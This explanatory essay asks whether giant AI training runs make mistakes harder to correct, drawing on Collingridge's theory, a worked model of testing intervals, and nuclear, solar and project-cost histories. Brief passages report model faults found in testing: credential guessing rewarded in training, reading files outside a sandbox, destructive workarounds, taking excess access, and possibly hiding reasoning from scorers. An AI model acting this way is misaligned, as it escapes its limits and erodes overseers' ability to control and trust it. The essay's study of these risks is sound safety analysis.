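# Do giant AI training runs make mistakes harder to correct?

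## The question, and what makes a technology easy or hard to correct

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models by having computers process an enormous body of examples and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its task. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes those weights. The runs for the most capable systems, known as frontier models, last weeks or months and use tens, sometimes hundreds, of thousands of specialised chips.

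Progress that depends on a few giant training runs may be hard to correct. A developer that has put most of a year and hundreds of millions of dollars into one run could discover at the end that something went wrong near the beginning, when the money is already gone and customers are waiting. Many small steps, with a test after each, seem likely to catch the same mistake sooner. A serious opposing view is that a handful of very large projects may be easier to watch and to stop than thousands of small ones.

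Four things are easy to confuse here: the size of a run, the time before anyone notices a fault, how much would be lost by giving up what the run produced, and how far people have come to depend on it. They often increase together, but they don't have to. For example, a fault in an enormous run may show within an hour, and a tiny software update may reach millions of machines before anyone has checked it properly.

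### Making a frontier model, and finding its faults

Developers start by training small models, varying the data and the design, and fitting scaling laws, which are curves that predict a model's error from its number of parameters (weights) and the amount of data and computation used to train it. They then extrapolate to the size they want. Faults that appear in the small models cost almost nothing to fix at this stage, but these experiments can't reveal faults that only large models have.

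The next step is pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training itself, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says pretraining takes weeks or months. The developer tracks the prediction error as it falls and saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which it can test or return to. Broken hardware or bad arithmetic tends to disturb the error curve. Bad habits learned from the data are harder to detect, because a half-trained model only continues text, which reveals little about how it will behave as an assistant.

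Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call a task together with its scoring rule an environment. If the scoring rule rewards a shortcut, the model learns it. Developers alternate between training and testing at this stage until they are satisfied with the results, so they have more chances to catch a fault than during pretraining.

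Testing during training does not catch every mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one set of weights but have different levels of safeguards, describes testing throughout post-training. Even so, some environments in which the model operates a computer inadvertently rewarded it for guessing credentials, and related cheating then appeared in environments outside the training set. Anthropic audited all the computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future runs, but this model had already trained on them.

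Other faults appear only in the last tests before release, or once the model is in use. An outside partner saw near-final versions of Fable 5.1 read files outside the isolated environment meant to contain them. The partner investigated and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same security hole. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but the discovery came one model late. In an earlier case, described in an April 2026 risk report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that its staff discovered the most worrying early behaviour while using the model for complex work, and that its test suite had not produced it. The behaviour included destructive workarounds and taking more access than the task allowed. The company added new reinforcement learning environments that penalised it, and did not have to repeat the pretraining.

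So a mistake discovered late is sometimes cheap to fix, depending largely on when it was made. Developers routinely correct a released model by training the existing weights further, which fixes many behavioural faults. But they may have to start again if the mistake is in the basic design or if pretraining has spread it through the whole model.

### Four premises and three replies

The case against giant runs rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

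1. AI progress comes through a few very large training runs.
2. The faults of such runs show late.
3. Late faults cost more to fix than early ones.
4. Smaller steps would achieve the same progress without drawbacks of equal weight.

The first premise was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Lockwood (2026) goes further in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. He helped to support the training of a very large model at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a technology supplier. From records of a couple of dozen commercial training runs, he concludes that developers would rather train moderately sized models for hours or days than huge ones for weeks or months. But so few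 runs, taken from the records one engineer happened to have, are weak evidence about frontier models, and the *International AI Safety Report* also finds that developers have continued to train larger models. It is still true that each generation of models depends on a pretraining run that only a few companies can afford, followed by many smaller steps, though this is a weaker form of the premise.

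The Anthropic cases are mixed evidence for the second premise, since testing during post-training found the credential guessing but missed the file reading. Lockwood gives another reason to worry about the length of a run itself. He reports that a run may look stable early on and still produce a useless model, and that people find it very hard to throw away weeks of training. He would much rather learn of the failure after a few hours.

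A fault found late can do more damage because the computation after it is wasted, customers build products on the faulty model, and the fault may outlive the model itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on gradual paths to AI catastrophe, suggests that developers' choices of training data and post-training constraints may pass to successor systems. The paper does not measure this, but it is plausible because developers often train one model on another's output. The training data for Fable 5.1, for example, included synthetic data generated by other models. Withdrawing a faulty model would not remove any traces it had left in later ones.

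The fourth premise is probably the most important, though it gets the least discussion. Even if the first three premises are all true, they give no reason to prefer small steps if small steps cannot reach the same capabilities or if they introduce equally bad faults.

Defenders of large projects have three replies, one of which is that large projects are easier to oversee. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of managing dangerous technologies and lists civil aviation and the operation of nuclear power among the successes. In both, the risk was concentrated in relatively few facilities or in highly standardised designs, and technically competent organisations ran them, so monitoring and sharing lessons became part of the system. Frontier training looks similar because it takes place at a few sites with known operators. But the article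 also attributes the success to the fact that hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle, and AI has no such consensus. It places artificial intelligence in a different group, among loosely defined technologies whose risks depend on how people use them and which are harder than usual to control. The oversight argument is therefore stronger for training models than for using them.

The next reply is that a developer can withdraw a model quickly. A company that runs a model on its own servers and offers it over the internet can do a rollback, replacing the faulty version with the earlier one without visiting any customers. This weakens the third premise, since even a fault that surfaces very late may be quick to remove from service. However, a rollback does not recover the computation used to train the faulty version, and it requires an earlier version worth returning to. It also does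 not work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Finally, a series of small steps protects only against faults that somebody finds between the steps. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error let the scoring code see the model's written-out reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. A model that is rewarded or penalised for its visible reasoning may learn to hide some of it, and Anthropic thinks some such effect is plausible. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training three models in succession gave Anthropic three chances to notice the error, but it still affected the third.

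### Collingridge's theory

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, studied the general problem of correcting technologies from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to say what to change. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 nobody could have predicted air pollution from traffic or the effects of lead in petrol, though changing the design would have been simple. Now that these harms are clear, the change is hard to make.

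The experts' survey of 2026 describes much the same bind for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, notes that he did not regard the bind as hopeless.

Collingridge's answer starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people are always liable to error. He thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, because people make decisions about a new technology in ignorance, without being able to calculate the risks. He therefore favored technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) set out his terms. Response time is the time it takes to discover and correct a mistake. Control cost is the cost of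 applying the remedy. A technology is insensitive to error when response time is short and the mistake makes little difference to the final outcome, compared with the correct choice.

Entrenchment makes a technology harder to correct. As a technology spreads, other technologies and habits adjust to it, until changing it would mean changing many other things. Collingridge described how this can reinforce itself in electricity supply. Planners forecast high growth in demand and build for it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. Because the planners count only shortage as an error, building more of the same always looks like the cautious choice. He also blamed entrenchment on competition, which can lead rivals to refine one approach and stop looking at others, and on the dogmatism of experts with a stake in the existing design.

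Which technologies are worst? Collingridge compared high-rise housing built from prefabricated parts, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and identified four marks of an inflexible technology:

- long lead time, the time between the decision to build something and its first use;
- large unit size;
- capital intensity, meaning that most of the cost falls before any benefit arrives;
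- dependence on specialised infrastructure.

Each of them makes mistakes more damaging. A long lead time, for instance, lets buyers commit to many copies before the first has run, as American utilities did with nuclear reactors.

An AI data centre has all four of Collingridge's marks of a technology that is hard to correct. Microsoft bought the site for its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Lockwood's example, in mid-2023 and is due to finish building in 2026. The design joins hundreds of thousands of chips in a single network. Lockwood argues that researchers have in the meantime found better ways to improve models than sheer scale, and he attributes the continued building mostly to sunk cost. The marks apply only in part to the models themselves. Training a model takes weeks or months, copying its weights costs almost nothing, and a data centre that produced a faulty model can start training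 a better one the next day, whereas a reactor with a design fault stays faulty.

He conceded that large, inflexible systems often bring economies of scale once they work, and that a society that insists on many small units for flexibility gives those up. But he claimed that the same features bring severe diseconomies if the decision turns out to be wrong, in the form of long response times and high control costs.

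Croy thinks this concession weakens Collingridge's argument more than Collingridge realized. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either, so the advice to seek flexibility gives no indication of how much to seek. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, a less flexible approach can be more reasonable. He would settle for a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct.

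Genus and Stirling, who are broadly sympathetic to Collingridge, report further criticisms. Some scholars object that he treats technology and society as separate, with society steering from outside; he answered that the story of a technology obviously includes its institutions. He never explains how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence against powerful interests. Others find his picture of control too mechanical. The most difficult criticism for the argument about AI is that some problems, such as climate change, seem to need fast change on a very large scale, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for small steps. Genus and Stirling reply that small steps can add up to radical change, but admit that the tension remains. Anyone who believes that delaying AI would itself do great harm, by delaying cures or letting a less careful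 rival take the lead, will raise the same objection to the fourth premise.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans twelve months of training, and a fault enters at the end of month 2. Suppose also that any later test would reveal the fault, and that the developer has a checkpoint from just before it entered.

Suppose a fault enters a twelve-month training run just after month 2. If the developer tests only at the end, it has to go back to month 2 and loses ten months of work. If it divides the work into twelve monthly runs, each continuing from the weights of the one before, and tests after each run, the third test finds the fault and the developer loses one month. But if it keeps the single long run and tests a checkpoint every week, it loses a week at most. In this example, the loss depends on the interval between tests, and the length of the run has no effect of its own.

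Greater size can also reduce the time a run takes. Lockwood points out that a run which takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000. The twelve-month run would likewise take a little over five weeks on ten times as many chips. With a single test at the end, the developer would still waste ten-twelfths of its computation, but it would learn of the mistake after about five weeks. Here a larger unit shortens the response time, the opposite of what one would expect from Collingridge's marks.

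Testing takes computation, especially as a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may need a short round of post-training before its behaviour is informative. Suppose each test takes *c* months of computation, faults arrive at an average rate of λ per month, and the developer tests every *T* months. A fault then goes unnoticed for *T*/2 months on average, and the work done in that time is wasted. The total overhead per month of training is roughly *c*/*T* + λ*T*/2, which is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ). With one fault every six months and tests that take a day's computation, the best interval is about 19 days, and tests and wasted work together take up about a tenth of the computation. This partly answers Croy, since the formula gives a definite amount of flexibility to aim for. He is still partly right, because the developer knows *c* but has to guess λ. If faults are four times rarer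 than the developer thinks, it should be testing half as often.

This assumes that a test can detect the fault. If the fault is undetectable until the model has received a certain amount of training, the developer loses all the training done from when the fault enters until the first test after it becomes detectable. Testing more often shortens only the wait for that test once the fault is detectable.

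| Schedule | Visible at once | Visible from the end of month 8 | Visible only at full scale (month 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 12-month run, tested at the end | 10 months lost | 10 months lost | 10 months lost |
| Twelve monthly runs, each tested | 1 month lost | 6 months lost | 10 months lost |
| One 12-month run, tested weekly | up to 1 week lost | about 6 months lost | 10 months lost |

The schedules no longer differ in the last column. Even ten months is optimistic, because it assumes that the developer knows when the fault entered. In practice the developer would look for the latest checkpoint that passed its tests, and every checkpoint up to month 11 passed. If it restarts from month 11, it will reach month 12 with the same fault. To avoid this, it has to work out the cause or train older checkpoints to full scale, one after another.

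If the developer on the monthly schedule releases each model that passes, then by month 12 it has released nine models with the hidden fault, and customers have built on them. But those models work at their own size and bring in money, so the developer can leave the month 11 model in service while it searches for the fault. That model is still useless as a starting point for the next step, and a developer that could not tell this would go on building on it.

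## Nuclear power: plants ordered before the first results came in

The monthly schedule in the worked example protects a developer only if it waits for each test result before taking the next step. In the 1960s, American electricity companies ordered dozens of large nuclear reactors before anyone had run one that size commercially. By the time they learned what the reactors really cost, in the mid-1970s, they had about 140 more in licensing or construction. Reactors have all of Collingridge's marks of an inflexible technology. But China later built reactors just as large, quickly and at a steady cost, so size can't be the whole explanation.

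### The American orders

By 1962 small, subsidised prototypes had shown that the light water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry heat away from the core, could produce power, but the power cost too much. Manufacturers expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt of capacity, but no utility wanted to bear the risk of building the first ones. In December 1963 General Electric took on that risk by agreeing to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt and to absorb any overrun. At that price, nuclear power was cheaper than coal there. Its main rival, Westinghouse, offered similar terms. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, count 13 of these "turnkey" contracts before General Electric stopped offering them in June 1966. They put the two manufacturers' losses at roughly $1 billion, a figure they call an educated guess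 at best.

Utilities kept ordering reactors after fixed prices were no longer offered. They ordered 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, mostly under contracts that made the buyer pay for overruns. The first full-scale commercial plants began operating only in 1968 and 1969, according to the *Innovation Pathway Study* written for the US Department of Energy (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). By then utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of new capacity, roughly the output of 70 large reactors. Few of the buyers had experience of their own to draw on, and about half of the utilities that ended up with reactors bought only one.

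Every plant completed in this build-out was ordered between 1963 and 1975. Utilities placed 13 more orders after that, but cancelled or indefinitely deferred them all. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), a chapter in a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that utilities had ordered 246 gigawatts of capacity in total and cancelled about 110. Cancelling was an expensive way to correct the mistake, because utilities had already spent almost $10 billion in total at 26 of the abandoned sites. They cancelled because of cost, but also because growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7 per cent a year to under 3.

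The first results were misleading. Many of the plants finished in 1970 and 1971 were turnkey plants, and the utilities reported the price they had paid, about $125 per kilowatt, rather than what the manufacturers had spent. Oyster Creek cost its owner $91 million and General Electric perhaps $170 million. The published figures made the early estimates look about right, and utilities ordered another 75 reactors in 1972 and 1973. The higher costs became clear only when plants built under ordinary contracts were finished. Their average reported cost was $425 per kilowatt for those finished in 1975 and $560 for those finished in 1976, far more than inflation could explain.

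The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compares utilities' estimates with the final cost of 75 plants. The figures below are "overnight" costs, which include land, labour, materials and equipment but not interest, as if the plant had been built in one night. They are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt, so the rise is not due to inflation.

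| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at the start | Estimate at 90% complete | Final cost | Final cost ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 583 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 877 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,105 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,773 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,160 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 1,937 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

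(Eight plants in the last two groups were still about 90 per cent complete, and for those the agency used the latest estimate as the final cost.)

The plants begun in 1966 and 1967 took an average of seven and a half years to build, so their actual cost, $623 per kilowatt, became known around 1974. Utilities starting work in 1974 and 1975 expected to pay $615. They seem to have learned from the first group's costs, but the plants they were building were different and cost nearly four times as much as they expected.

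Montgomery and Quirk think the buyers were not foolish. Coal and coal plants were also becoming more expensive, a reactor made a utility less dependent on any one fuel, and a regulated monopoly could pass overruns on to its customers. In 1970 a utility had only a few years of nuclear construction to learn from, and the plants already finished seemed to have come in under budget. If this defence is right, better judgement would not have helped much, because the figures the buyers needed did not exist yet. Only slower ordering would have helped, but with demand growing at 7 per cent a year, a utility that waited would have had to build something else in the meantime.

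### Why bigger reactors did not become cheaper

The typical reactor on order grew from about 600 megawatts in the mid-1960s to 1,000 or more in the mid-1970s. The reasoning was that a plant needs one site, one control room and one set of licences whatever its size, so a larger plant spreads these costs over more kilowatts.

The Energy Information Administration found that, with construction time held fixed, a reactor 25 per cent larger cost 12 per cent less per kilowatt. But the larger reactor also took 18 per cent longer to build, and the longer construction was associated with a 22 per cent higher cost. Together, the two effects (0.88 × 1.22 ≈ 1.07) made the larger reactor about 7 per cent more expensive per kilowatt.

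The fitted equations, which Gillespie and colleagues reproduce, give the same result for any change of size. If *S* is the size of the reactor and *L* its construction time, cost per kilowatt varies as *S*^−0.57 × *L*^1.21, while *L* itself varies as *S*^0.73. Together, these make cost per kilowatt vary as *S*^0.32, so doubling the size would raise it by about a quarter. The estimate is rough. Treating the errors in the coefficients as independent gives an exponent of 0.32 plus or minus 0.31, so the data hardly distinguish a modest increase in cost with size from no effect. They do count against the large saving that the buyers expected. The same equations imply that a reactor 25 per cent larger would still have been cheaper per kilowatt if it had taken less than about 11 per cent longer to build.

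Construction time is partly a stand-in for things the agency could not measure, such as design changes, new safety rules and idle workers. The agency warns that shortening construction would not in itself have cut costs. It also points out that when rules are changing, a plant that takes longer to build is more likely to be half-finished when a new rule arrives, and crews then have to redo completed work. Size and changing rules therefore made each other's effects worse.

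The clearest case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. Regulators responded with new safety rules, which they applied to finished reactors and to those still under construction. They were correcting a real mistake, but utilities had already poured much of the concrete. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the average cost per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, rose from $1,363 for General Electric reactors finished before the accident to $5,971 for those finished after it, and from $1,454 to $4,094 for Westinghouse reactors.

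The accident can't account for all of that, since costs had been rising steeply for a decade before it. Half-built plants also didn't all suffer equally. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, points to St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which its owner finished in six years at a relatively competitive cost. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* records that even that plant cost about 50 per cent more than its near-twin of 1976. The same chapter finds that, among plants due for completion in the mid-1980s, the most expensive cost over four times as much per kilowatt as the cheapest. National rules were the same for both, so a good deal must have depended on who was building. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction built for about 35 per cent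 less than those that hired outside managers.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, looked for the cause of rising costs in the plants themselves. They first checked designs separately, because an average over many designs could hide savings from repetition, and found that repetition had not made any single design cheaper. In three of the four standard American designs they tracked, the first plant was the cheapest of its design. They then divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 components and compared costs between 1976 and 1987. Although the reactor design stayed the same, the cost rose, and indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 per cent of the increase.

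Part of the trouble was that workers on the sites got less done. The amount of steel and concrete they installed per hour fell five or six times faster than in construction generally, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. In interviews, workers described waiting for tools, materials or another crew to get out of the way, and by one estimate they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours. Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, and attribute roughly 30 per cent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspections and checks that interrupted the work. Regulation as a whole probably accounted for more, because safety also influenced the design changes and the researchers could not separate out that effect. The Energy Information Administration concluded that analysts agreed on a list of causes, including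 forced design changes and misjudged economies of scale, but not on how much each had contributed.

### France and the standard fleet

France avoided much of the American disorder. One state utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of the same design, under stable rules. It built 58 reactors, starting with 34 of 900 megawatts under licence from Westinghouse, then 20 of 1,300 megawatts and four of 1,500 megawatts to a new French design called the N4.

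*An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program* (Grubler 2009) estimates that France's last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as its first, after inflation. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last, the N4. Grubler attributes most of the increase to redesign. EDF, the state utility, wanted larger units, French manufacturers wanted more French components, and the atomic energy commission wanted a design of its own. The changes improved safety, but he thinks safety was never the main motive.

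The rise itself is not in dispute, but more recent data suggest it was smaller. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, describe the French increase as "at least twofold". Differences in data and method help to explain the gap. Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he divided EDF's total spending in each year among the reactors under construction, using an assumed pattern of spending. This method is weakest for the last years, when only a few N4 reactors were being built, and without those reactors his own figures show a rise of about 2.4 times. His totals also include interest during construction, which grows as construction slows, while Liu and colleagues compare overnight costs, which exclude it. Later researchers also had firmer numbers, because the French national audit office published costs for each plant in 2012, after his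 study.

Standard designs also risk common faults, defects that every copy shares. Grubler mentions design flaws, in the reactor lids for example, that forced EDF to refit every reactor in a series. A far more disruptive fault emerged in late 2021, when EDF inspected Civaux 1, an N4 reactor that had first produced power more than twenty years earlier, and found cracks in the pipes of its emergency cooling system. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain slowly cracks in contact with hot water. EDF shut the other three N4 reactors, then found similar cracks in the 1,300-megawatt series. It eventually treated 16 reactors as the most at risk.

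EDF's French nuclear output fell 23 per cent, from 360.7 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, according to its annual results. Maintenance postponed during the pandemic caused some of the loss. France normally exports electricity, but in 2022 it was a net importer for the first time since 1980, according to the grid operator RTE. The shortfall came during a European energy crisis, and France, which got about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, could not do without them while EDF replaced the pipes. EDF traced the cracks mainly to the layout of the pipes, which differs between reactor series, and the old 900-megawatt reactors were much less affected. The redesigns had made the French fleet more expensive, but they also limited the damage by keeping one fault from affecting every reactor.

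### China

China is the main exception to this history. Liu and colleagues collected construction costs for Chinese plants and found that costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. China had 58 reactors in operation in 2024 and more than 30 under construction. A reactor there usually takes five to six years to build, roughly half as long as in France or the United States.

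Liu and colleagues give most of the credit to Chinese suppliers, who took over the work in stages. Until 2005, China imported reactors, while its own firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. It then built about 30 reactors to two domestic designs, one derived from a French model, and made more of the critical components itself. Some Chinese-made parts cost half as much as imported ones. State-owned builders also had cheap loans, guaranteed electricity prices and a central regulator that kept the rules steady and coordinated the designs.

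In the Belfer Center seminar *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu discussed explanations for nuclear costs that did not fit. Plant size made little difference to cost, although most of the plants were close to one gigawatt, so there was little variation to study. Practice helped less than one might expect. Firms became faster at putting up the structures but slower at installing equipment, which had become more complex and varied between designs. When China adopted new foreign designs after the Fukushima accident of 2011, the first units were slow and expensive there too. When China built its own newest design in Pakistan, it cost about twice as much as at home.

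These cost figures deserve some caution. Liu took them from news reports, company documents and environmental filings, and subtracted interest at an assumed rate of 3.5 per cent. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that there is little independently verified cost data from China. State-owned companies may have reasons to report low costs, and cheap loans and labour can lower costs even if the design is no better. But the construction times are much easier to check, and they support the same conclusion.

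Outside China, instability looks like a more direct cause of delays and rising costs than size. China has built one-gigawatt reactors on time and at a predictable cost, so size alone doesn't explain the problems elsewhere. Regulation alone is also hard to blame, because French costs rose even though the rules were stable. In the Belfer Center seminar, Liu pointed out that French costs stayed fairly level within each design and jumped when EDF moved to the next. American utilities and regulators changed almost everything at once, while China did best in the years when it built the same design repeatedly. Size still mattered because each larger model was a new design, and longer construction left more time for something to change.

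### From reactors to AI models

The part of the nuclear experience that carries over most directly to AI is committing to new projects before the first results are in. The number of orders a buyer places before seeing any results is roughly the rate of ordering multiplied by the time the first results take to arrive. For American reactors that time was five years or more, and the true costs took even longer to become clear. For AI models it is far shorter, but so is the interval between models. If a fault takes four months to show in use and a developer starts training a new model every two months, two more models will be under way before anyone knows about the fault. Anthropic's scoring error, which affected three models in succession, was a small example of this problem.

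A change in chip design can disrupt a half-built data centre, much as new safety rules disrupted the American reactors during construction. Larger reactors took longer to build, which reversed the savings from their size, whereas adding chips usually makes a training run shorter. A new safety requirement is also easier to meet partway through a training run than partway through building a reactor, because a developer can often test a checkpoint against it or add some post-training instead of rebuilding a physical structure.

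The largest difference is how long the product lasts. A reactor runs for decades, so its owner has to repair a design fault or live with it, as EDF did at Civaux. Developers replace a model within months or a few years, and few would keep a badly flawed one for long if they had a better one. All copies of a model share every fault, much as the N4 reactors did, but the developer can replace the copies on its own servers all at once. The drawback of a short life is that a fault may not show until after the model has been replaced. Civaux 1 ran for more than twenty years before an inspection found the cracks. If a model's fault took even two years to show, developers could by then have passed it on to later models through their training data.

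## Solar power and the cost record of 11,011 projects

China kept its reactor costs steady by building the same designs repeatedly. Solar power relies on far more repetition. Manufacturers join solar cells into panels, and builders join panels into arrays and arrays into farms, so even the largest solar farm consists of copies of one small unit. Engineers call such technology modular. The world had about 2,100 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, according to Columbia Business School's *Scaling Solar* (2026). At 400 watts a panel, that is more than five billion panels, compared with the 58 reactors France built.

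### How repetition corrects mistakes

A large factory makes thousands of solar panels a day. Its engineers can try a new cell design on one production line, measure the results and change the next batch. If a panel in a solar farm fails, the owner replaces it while the others keep producing electricity.

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes the same process in a school-building programme in Nepal that Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, helped to plan. The programme needed 20,000 schools and classrooms, and the planners used three standard designs, depending on the slope of the site. Builders covered 19 districts in the first year, and the planners applied that experience to the remaining districts until the programme had reached all 75. It finished years ahead of schedule. Flyvbjerg credits the repetition and speed, which let builders try a few schools, learn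 from them and go to full scale only when they had mastered the work.

The planners could not have learned everything by building one school after another. They made the schools earthquake-proof from the start, which is cheap at the design stage. The next major earthquake came in 2015, about a decade after the last districts were finished. If the planners had waited for an earthquake to reveal the need for this protection, they would already have built thousands of schools without it.

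### Learning rates

The usual measure of improvement through repetition is the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, noticed the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in such technologies, gives the standard formula. If a unit costs *c*₀ when cumulative production is *z*₀, then at cumulative production *z* it costs

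*c* = *c*₀ × (*z*/*z*₀)^−α

and the learning rate is 1 − 2^−α. For solar panels the learning rate is about 20 per cent, which makes α about 0.32.

Suppose panels cost $1 per watt when manufacturers have made 1 gigawatt of them, and the cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. Panels then cost 80 cents per watt at 2 gigawatts, 64 cents at 4, and about 11 cents after ten doublings, at 1,024 gigawatts. The first doubling takes 1 more gigawatt and the tenth takes another 512, so the cost keeps falling quickly only if production keeps growing.

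The formula describes how cost and output have moved together, but it doesn't prove that making more panels caused the fall in cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, point out that production has grown roughly exponentially, so a rule in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year predicts about as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) suggests that early findings of a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling of output in many industries almost certainly came from biased samples. Some of the improvement in solar also came from much bigger factories. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, cite an estimate that these account for over a third of the fall in panel costs between 2001 and 2012, though the panels themselves stayed small.

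Wind power is a useful comparison because wind turbines have grown, while solar panels have stayed about the same size. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of the equipment from the remaining costs of building a wind or solar farm, such as installation and permits. For solar, both have fallen by about 12 per cent a year since 1990. For wind, turbine costs fell by about 4 per cent a year, but the remaining costs did not fall. They suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which cancels the savings from installers' experience. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it directly. Even if they are right, larger turbines were also a major reason that wind power became cheaper.

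A falling price is only indirect evidence that manufacturers are correcting mistakes. They quickly notice a fault that wastes material or slows the production line, but a defect that halved a panel's life might take ten years to show, and by then the factory would have shipped millions of panels with it.

### What the project data show

If repeated units make mistakes easier to correct, projects built from them should run into trouble less often. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) tests a version of this idea on 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. It measures cost overrun as the actual cost divided by the cost estimated when the owner made the final decision to build, excluding inflation. A value of 1.0 means the project was on budget. The data come from written records such as accounts and audits, and exclude interviews and newspaper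 reports.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share that overran by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7.1% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 1.14 | 9.6% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6% |

They then labelled solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines "modular natives", meaning modular from their conception, and the other 19 types "other". The modular projects had a mean overrun of 1.12 and the others 1.54.

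Their main claim is that the two groups face different kinds of risk. To show this, they fitted a Pareto distribution to the projects that went over budget. In this distribution, the share of projects with an overrun greater than *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, for values above some threshold. (This α is unrelated to the one in the learning formula.) A small α means that extreme overruns are common. For modular projects α was 2.63, so an overrun twice as large is about one-sixth as common. For the others α was 0.97, so it is about half as common.

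The value of α determines whether the fitted curve has a finite average and a finite variance, the usual measure of spread. When α is 1, overruns twice as large are half as common, so they add just as much to the total, as does each further doubling. The average is therefore infinite. Real projects never cost an infinite amount, but the average of any sample is unstable because one new disaster can shift it. When α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. Above 2, both are finite, and a planner can set aside a sensible reserve based on past projects.

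IT projects illustrate the instability. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported a mean overrun of 27 per cent in 1,471 projects, but the mean was 73 per cent in the much larger sample of 2026. The most extreme case, reported in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), is a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That one job raises the mean overrun of the 4,677 projects in the paper's cost data by about 6 percentage points, although the median project came in exactly on budget.

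### How far to trust the comparison

The result about infinite risk probably reflects IT more than one-off building in general. IT projects make up more than half of the "other" group, and according to a companion paper, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), IT is the only one of the 23 project types with an α of 1 or below. Percival, who summarises that paper in a newsletter on government projects, gives IT's α as 0.92. Nuclear plants and dams overrun badly, but their average overrun is finite. Even for IT, whether the average is finite depends on where one starts the tail of the distribution. In 2022 Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted the curve to IT projects that had cost at least twice their budget. Converted to the scale used here, the resulting α was about 1.3, which implies a finite average. It fell below 1 only when they fitted the curve to projects that had cost at least seven times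 their budget.

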